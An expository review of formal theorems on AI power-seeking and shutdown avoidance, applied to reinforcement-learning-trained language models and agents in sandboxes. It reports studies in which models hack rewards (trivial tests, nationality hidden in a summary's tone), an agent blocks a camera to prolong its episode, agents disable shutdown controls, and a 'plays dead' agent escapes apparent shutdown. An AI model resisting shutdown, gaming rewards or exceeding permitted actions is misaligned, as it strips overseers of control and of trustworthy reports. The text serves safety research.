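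The agent then meets a state that was absent from training, as were all the states it can reach from there. One action is certain to lead to a terminal state that represents shutdown, and the others lead elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar reason that training places no limits on the rewards of these states, so permuting those rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another. The permuted settings therefore belong to the set, as the condition requires.

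This step also assumes that no action from a training state can lead to an unseen state. Suppose a training level had a door that the agent never opened, with an unseen room behind it. If a permutation put a very high reward in that room, opening the door would be the best action, and the new goal would no longer fit the agent's behaviour in training.

### A payment that comes once

The proof works by swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, meaning one that the agent can return to again and again with certainty. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits the agent can make to such a state, where a visit on the next step counts as 1, a visit on the step after that as γ, and so on. The agent visits the shutdown state only once. If R(off) and R(rec) are the two rewards, then

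value of shutting down = γ · R(off)

value of revisiting the recurrent state ≥ γ · V · R(rec)

Proposition 3 supposes that V is greater than 1 and that shutting down is best. R(off) must then be higher than R(rec), since otherwise the repeated visits would be worth more. After the swap, the recurrent state is worth at least γ · V · R(off) and shutting down only γ · R(rec), so shutting down is no longer best. (The argument leaves aside the case where both rewards are zero.)

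The discount rate γ matters through V, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so every recurrent state has a discount rate above which V exceeds 1. From the Dock, the robot passes through the Corridor and then stays in a room, so V is γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ > 1/2. If the robot had to pass through ℓ states on the way, V would be γ^ℓ/(1 − γ). V would then exceed 1 for a room behind at most 21 such states at γ = 0.9, and at most 458 at γ = 0.99.

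Theorem 2 says that if n recurrent states have V above 1, the agent's choice is n-fold retargetable away from shutdown. The n swaps never produce the same goal, because each moves the high shutdown reward to a different state, which then has the highest reward of the n. To get the fraction, suppose that a members of an orbit favour shutdown. At least n·a other members then favour avoiding it, so shutdown gets at most

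a/(a + n·a) = 1/(n + 1)

of the orbit, leaving ties aside, and avoiding shutdown gets at least n/(n + 1). With two rooms at the Dock and γ above 1/2, that is two-thirds. A higher discount rate brings more distant states into the count and raises the fraction.

In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent in a terminal state keeps receiving that state's reward forever, whereas in Krakovna and Kramar's, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once. This greatly changes the probability that going out is optimal at the Dock, as the following table shows for γ = 0.9 and rewards that are independent uniform draws.

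| Range of rewards | Off pays | One room beyond the Corridor | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | For ever | 50% | 65% |
| 0 to 1 | Once | 98% | 99.9% |
| −1 to 1 | Once | 50% | 75% |

With one room, going out gives the robot no more choice than powering down does. In the second row, going out is still best 98% of the time, but only because the robot can keep collecting rewards that are never negative. When rewards are as likely to be negative as positive, this advantage disappears and only the effect of the second room remains.

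Krakovna and Kramar's swap also requires nonnegative rewards. Suppose Off has a reward of −0.1, both rooms −0.2 and the Corridor 0. Powering down is best because the agent then receives a negative reward only once, and it stays best after Off and the Kitchen trade rewards. The theorem's guarantee for the second row is only 1/2 with one room and 2/3 with two, so most of the tendency there comes from how the model assigns reward for being off.

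### Would training on shutdown help?

Krakovna and Kramar make several simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal, which training picks at random from the compatible set. There are finitely many states and actions, rewards are nonnegative, and the discount rate is high. The agent can't get from the new state to any state it saw in training.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the goal is chosen at random. Suppose engineers offered an agent the chance to shut down in a thousand training levels and trained it to accept every time. As long as the new states, including the new shutdown state, did not appear in training, the theorem would still give n/(n + 1). The compatible set contains every arrangement of rewards over the new states, so in the theorem nothing the agent learned about shutting down carries over. But trained networks do apply what they learned to new situations,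 as the CoinRun agent did when it kept going to the end of levels it had never seen. Training could similarly produce an agent that accepts shutdown in new places, or one that has learned to accept it only where it was tested. Counting the possible rewards equally can't show which is more likely.

Giving every goal an equal chance also raises a technical problem, because no uniform distribution exists over all nonnegative reward functions. Capping the rewards solves this, and the proof only requires reward functions in the same orbit to be equally likely.

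Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes the theorem as "analytic, not experimental" and says that its idealising assumption is training-compatibility instead of optimality. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the theorem among the formal arguments that AI systems would be hard to shut down. He again objects that existential risk doesn't follow without substantial further assumptions. The new state in the theorem can be any unfamiliar state, including one where the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe.

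### Small changes instead of new worlds

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave.

Their first theorem covers agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy whose value is less than ε below the optimum reaches a safe state within N steps on average. Then, if the environment changes by a small enough amount, every policy whose value is less than ε/2 below the new optimum reaches a safe state within N + 1 steps on average. The size of the change depends on the distance between states, and two states are close if each action brings similar rewards in both and leads to states that are also close.

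An agent can keep choosing to shut down under small changes to its rewards if shutting down is worth enough more than the alternative. Suppose again that the agent receives Off's reward forever after shutting down, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0.9 for Off, 0.5 for each room and 0 for the Corridor. From the Dock, shutting down brings 8.1 in later rewards and going out brings about 4.05. If every reward shifts by up to 0.1 against shutting down, shutting down is still better, at 7.2 to 4.95. Swapping the rewards of Off and the Kitchen reverses the choice, but it changes both by 0.4. The orbit counts include reward functions this far from the original, so they are compatible with an agent that reliably shuts down under small changes.

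The theorem also requires that no unsafe state in the new environment closely resembles a safe one. Gunter and colleagues show why with an agent that "plays dead". They redirect every route to shutdown into a state that looks like shutdown, but from which the agent can escape with a small probability δ at each step. With δ = 0.001, it would stay there for about a thousand steps before escaping. The change to the environment is tiny, but no policy, nearly optimal or not, ever reaches real shutdown, because the route no longer exists. The example therefore describes a faulty off switch as much as a deceptive agent.

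A second theorem covers a fixed policy whose actions change smoothly with its input, and Gunter and colleagues intend it to include language models. It limits how fast the probability of reaching shutdown can fall as the environment changes. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent might still shut down. It is close to 1 if the agent tends to wander for a long time first. With one safe state and a small enough change, the fall per unit of change is less than

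(1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

which is 6 for λ = 0.5, 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99. In the last case, even a total change of 0.0001 in the transition probabilities could make the limit useless.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice. A more capable model may also distinguish tests from real use more sharply, increasing the distance between them in the second theorem's measure. Reaching shutdown eventually is also a weak standard of safety. With an added one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at every step, any agent would stop after a million steps on average, whatever it did before then. An agent that resists shutdown for a while can still meet the standard.

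### Turner's reassessment

Turner had presented the theorems to a wider audience in an online post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In May 2023 he added a note at the top, where he described the post as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

Turner's reason is that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In training, a reward helps determine how the algorithm changes the network after a piece of experience. Turner compares it to a learning rate set separately for each data point. The trained network may do well on its training tasks without having reward as its goal. If so, we can't infer what trained agents will do directly from what is optimal for most reward functions.

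An online commenter, ricraz, had made a related objection some years earlier, arguing that a randomly initialised network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal. Turner replied that optimal behaviour was a sensible place to start, and that a capable agent would notice that most goals are easier to achieve if it stays on. He later wrote that ricraz had been right about optimal policies and that ignoring the objection had made his own work much less useful.

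Turner still thinks we can learn interesting things from the theorems about utility functions that an agent holds internally and uses to plan. But he prefers the later work on retargetability because it might apply to realistic training. Applying it means studying the training process and asking whether permuting the rewards in training would move the final behaviour from one set of outcomes to another. DQN fails this test in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it explores too little, and a network that never forms goals might fail it for a different reason.

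Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the objection, since the learned goal in their model can differ from the training reward. They still assume that there is a goal and that training draws it at random. In an online exchange, Turner doubted that these assumptions describe language models, and one of the authors replied that the result assumes standard reinforcement learning and was not meant for language models.

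A learned agent could also avoid shutdown for reasons unrelated to how many options it has. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a person wants an agent to shut down. The agent may come to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, which would give it a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

As of late 2026, no experiment appears to have trained agents in environments that differ only in whether an action closes off options. The shutdown study that Thorstad treats as the most comprehensive so far gave language models different instructions about shutdown but did not vary what they could reach afterwards.

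The four-state fork would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train one group of agents with state n and another without it, using the same algorithm and the same distribution of rewards. At γ = 0.9 with independent uniform rewards, optimal agents would enter m 65% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. Agents trained on the fork itself might learn the optimal action. For a harder test, researchers could train them elsewhere and present the fork as a new situation, where their choices would depend on what they had learned.

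## Language models trained on single answers and with tools

Developers use reinforcement learning on language models in two main ways. In the first, the model gives a single answer to a prompt and receives a score, which makes the set-up a bandit problem. In the second, the model works through many steps with files, a command line and a step limit. This set-up contains transitions that close off options, but it only partly meets the theorems' other conditions.

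*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes both training on single answers and training with tools as decision processes. An episode is one attempt at a task.

| | Single answers | Work with tools |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The state of the world, which the model sees only in part |
| Action | A whole text | A text, or a command that can change the world |
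| What follows | The episode ends | A new state, which depends on the action and sometimes on chance |
| Reward | One score for the answer | A score for completing the task, sometimes with smaller ones for progress |
| Steps | 1 | More than 1 |
| Discount rate | 1, with no effect | Between 0 and 1 |

### One prompt, one answer

When a language model is trained on single answers, the prompt is the context and the whole answer is one action. The next prompt comes from a fixed collection, whatever the model answered. The bandit proof therefore applies, and no answer gives the model more POWER than another.

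The proof treats the whole answer as one action, but a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token rules out every answer that doesn't begin with the text so far. Suppose the model can write only the letters a and b, can stop at any point, and must stop after two letters. It has seven possible answers: the empty one, a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. Three of them begin with a, while stopping at once allows only the empty one. If each answer has its own reward, most reward functions favour starting with a over stopping at once.

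This advantage concerns only which text the model can still write. Every answer ends the episode, and none changes which prompt comes next.

### Files, a shell and a step budget

In the second set-up, a model might have to repair a program inside a sandbox, an isolated computer system that the developer controls. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks formally. At each turn, the model chooses a command based on all earlier commands and outputs. After at most T turns, a checking program scores the run.

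| Transition | What it closes off within the episode |
|---|---|
| Reading a file | Nothing beyond the step it costs |
| Editing a file that has a saved copy | Nothing lasting, if enough steps remain to restore the file |
| Deleting a file with no backup | Every final state that contains the file, unless the model can write it again from what it has read |
| Spending a step | Every final state that needs all the remaining steps |
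| Submitting the work, which ends the episode | Every final state except the present one |

The type of command doesn't always determine which row applies. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested recovery with files, databases and the version-control system Git. Whether they could undo a change depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since. They also compared two guards that ask for approval before risky actions. In 29 recorded runs with attacks, a guard based on reversibility held back the relevant action every time, while one that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18.

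*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the model's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the world, which is only partly restorable. It leaves spent tokens and time out of the agent's state because nobody can recover them. But the step count determines what the model can still reach, so the power-seeking theorems need it in the state.

Once the state includes the step count, every command closes off some states, because the count never goes back. As with terminal answers, this gives no command an advantage if they all use the same amount of the step budget. The budget affects the comparison when one command uses more of it than another, or when waiting leaves too few steps to finish.

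Suppose the sandbox holds one file with no backup. The model can delete the file, read it, or submit, and the episode ends after at most three commands.

| What has its own reward | Outcomes after deleting first | Outcomes after reading first | Outcomes after submitting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final contents of the sandbox | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The whole transcript | 7 | 7 | 1 |

In the first row, reading first is at least as good as the alternatives under every reward function, because the model can still delete the file or leave it. If the model can run only one command, reading loses this advantage, because it can then lead only to the outcome where the file remains, while deleting leads only to the outcome where it is gone.

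The transcript in the second row is a version of ofer's action log. It records commands even when they have no effect, so a model that has deleted the file can still produce as many transcripts as one that has read it. A model that submits first can produce only one transcript, because the environment then accepts no further commands. The robot at the Dock could still press its buttons in Off, though they did nothing, so its log produced a tie.

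The transcript also matters because Turner and colleagues' theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state, but a model in a sandbox sees only the outputs of its commands. Treating the full history as the state satisfies that assumption, but the count then follows the second row unless the reward ignores most of the history.

### What a reset restores

Before each episode, the developer resets the sandbox to its starting state, which restores any files the model deleted and the full step budget. Closing off an option can therefore affect the reward only within the same episode. Across episodes, the set-up is again a bandit, with the task as the context and the model's whole course of action as a single choice.

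Training of this kind gives no weight to options that would matter only after the episode ends. If the checking program tests only whether the repaired program runs, a model that deletes the project's backups just before submitting gets the same reward as one that keeps them. The model likewise gets no reward for being able to act after the episode ends, although it can lose reward if the episode ends early.

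Deployed agents usually have no such reset. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Undoing external effects, such as a payment or a deletion, is rarer still. A deployed model can therefore close off options that a reset would have restored in training.

The reset determines what training rewards but not what the model learns. A model that learned to protect files because its tests needed them might also protect files that no test checks. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown can't be used to predict this or rule it out, because it assumes that training selects at random among the goals that fit the training rewards.

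### When the reward is one fixed test

Farsightedness depends on the training method. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the environment gives one score between 0 and 1 after the last turn. If the method credits that score equally to every step, the discount rate within the episode is effectively 1. Rewards in later episodes have no weight.

Training over many steps can also be fairly short-sighted. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and revise kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model received credit for the scores of later revisions, with a discount rate of 0.4 or 0.8. Over eight turns, adding up the scores with a rate of 0.4 gave the best results. At that rate, a score three turns ahead has a weight of 0.064. In the four-state fork with independent uniform rewards, an optimal agent with the same discount rate would choose the branch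 with more options about 57% of the time.

The symmetry condition is harder to apply because a fixed test is a single reward function, and the orbit count doesn't determine which action that function favours. The model should keep the file if the test needs it, but delete it if the test requires an empty folder.

Tests also give the same score to many different final states. Suppose the model can reach 100 final states, deleting a file leaves only 50 of them reachable, and the test accepts k of the 100. Suppose the model also has enough steps to delete the file later. We can then count the ways of choosing which k states pass.

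| Final states that pass | Share of the orbit in which deleting the file makes passing impossible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 3% |

For the other reward functions in the orbit, deleting the file now and keeping it are equally good. Deleting it is never better, so in the theorems' sense most reward functions favour keeping it. But a test that accepts many outcomes leaves little incentive to keep the file.

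Developers train models on many tasks, each with its own test, and this collection might stand in for an orbit. The tests would have to treat different final states roughly alike, and nobody appears to have measured whether they do. This seems unlikely, because people write tests to check for finished work. A model might learn to preserve files because most tests need them, not because preserving them keeps more states reachable.

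### Learners that found a hidden link

The bandit result for single answers fails if an answer affects later prompts or scores. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied whether learners would exploit such a link even when designed to be short-sighted. In their test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

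| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted total only if γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which should make the agent defect. A simple learner defected almost every time.

They then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner still updated only on its immediate reward, but the selection step favoured those benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

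A second method, Q-learning, failed without any selection step. It estimates the reward of each action from experience, and in three of five runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, cooperation mostly earned 0 and defection mostly earned −1/2. Its estimates therefore attributed to cooperation a benefit that came from the previous round.

Neither move closes off any options, since the agent can cooperate or defect in every round, so the experiment is about farsightedness and not power. It shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. The same problem could arise if developers trained a language model on single answers but chose which version to keep by how users behaved weeks later.

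Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the benefit of cooperating. This largely restored defection in the game, although ten learners with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved predictions of what users would click but also changed users' interests faster.

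### MONA: optimising one step at a time

More recent work makes language models short-sighted on purpose. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, because an overseer may not recognise the first step as part of a harmful plan.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The environment still carries the effects of each action forward, but training credits an action only with

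immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base it on what actually happens next. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the action with the rewards of later steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary learner has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA learner has an incentive to control only the current ones. It might still try to win approval by misleading the overseer.

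They compared the two methods on three tasks with the same supervision.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

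In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the nationality had little effect on the MONA model's decisions.

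The third task, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to the power-seeking theorems. An agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Without discounting, this gives more reward than pushing in one box as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The ordinary agent blocked the camera, and the MONA agent pushed in one box and let the episode end. When Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimise over more steps, it became more likely to block the camera.

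*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the experiment and adds a version with learned approval. The agents in that version were under-optimised, and it remains open whether longer training would restore their performance or bring back the hacking.

Blocking the camera keeps the second box within reach, much as going out at the Dock keeps the two rooms within reach. The result supports the farsightedness condition, because shortening the horizon removed the behaviour while the grid and the rewards stayed the same. But Farquhar and colleagues did not measure POWER, and they tested only one reward function, under which avoiding the end of the episode led to more reward.

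The overseer's approval can also bring back the incentive to keep options open. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future value of acting optimally, MONA produces an optimal policy for the original task. Such a policy keeps options open whenever a farsighted agent would. MONA therefore removes this incentive only to the extent that the overseer doesn't approve of actions that keep options open.

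Basing approval on real outcomes caused a different problem. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision, then based approval on the result. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone.

MONA can also reduce performance. A model can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see in advance, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts in its match against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, and it doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean less reward or fewer long hacks. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to earn 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

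### Comparisons of single-step and multi-step training

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to compare single-step with multi-step training of language models and measure whether the models preserve options. Several experiments vary one part of this comparison.

Baronio and colleagues trained the same base model with single-turn and with multi-turn training. With 16 attempts of eight turns each, both versions solved 82% of the tasks. The best kernels ran at 1.10 times the speed of the standard implementation after multi-turn training and at 0.85 times after single-turn training. The model could revise an earlier kernel at any turn, so a bad kernel used up only one turn.

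Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after multi-turn training. One of their tasks was FrozenLake, a game where the player must cross ice without falling into a hole. They gave each model eight attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Share of the full step budget | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% |

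Zhu and colleagues also compared single moves from the same positions. The trained model chose the better move in 42.8% of ordinary FrozenLake positions, but in 65.7% of positions that followed a deliberate mistake. Training had mainly improved recovery from errors, which is of little use when an error is permanent. They warn about this problem in financial and database operations, but did not test whether the model avoided irreversible moves in particular. Varying the step budget during training raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the full budget.

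The length of training episodes can also affect when a model stops. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents trained with a short limit often ended evaluation episodes long before they had to. Agents trained with longer limits learned more slowly, and the benefit of a longer limit depended on the type of website. Stopping early closes off options, but these agents may simply have learned a habit that suited short episodes.

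Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed a language model through training on answers that a program can check. They gave each version 76 prompts about behaviour related to power-seeking, such as evading shutdown or copying itself, and another model judged whether the responses showed such reasoning. The share that did was 25.0% before preference training and reinforcement learning, 46.1% early in the reinforcement learning and 11.8% at the end. For a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. Two judges agreed on only about 69% of the smaller model's responses, so the levels are uncertain. The bandit result predicts neither the rise nor the fall, and the study had no group with multi-step training for comparison.

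In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten trained models as agents in sandboxes. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control, that the instructions usually forbade. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the official procedure could not succeed, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the matching baseline. The researchers changed what the agents could reach by permitted means, but only after training.

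A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks in the same sandbox. One copy would be rewarded only for the immediate result of each command, and the other for the whole episode. Researchers could then count how often each copy deletes a file that has no backup and that a later step might need. Repeating the test with backups would show whether any difference depends on deletion being permanent.
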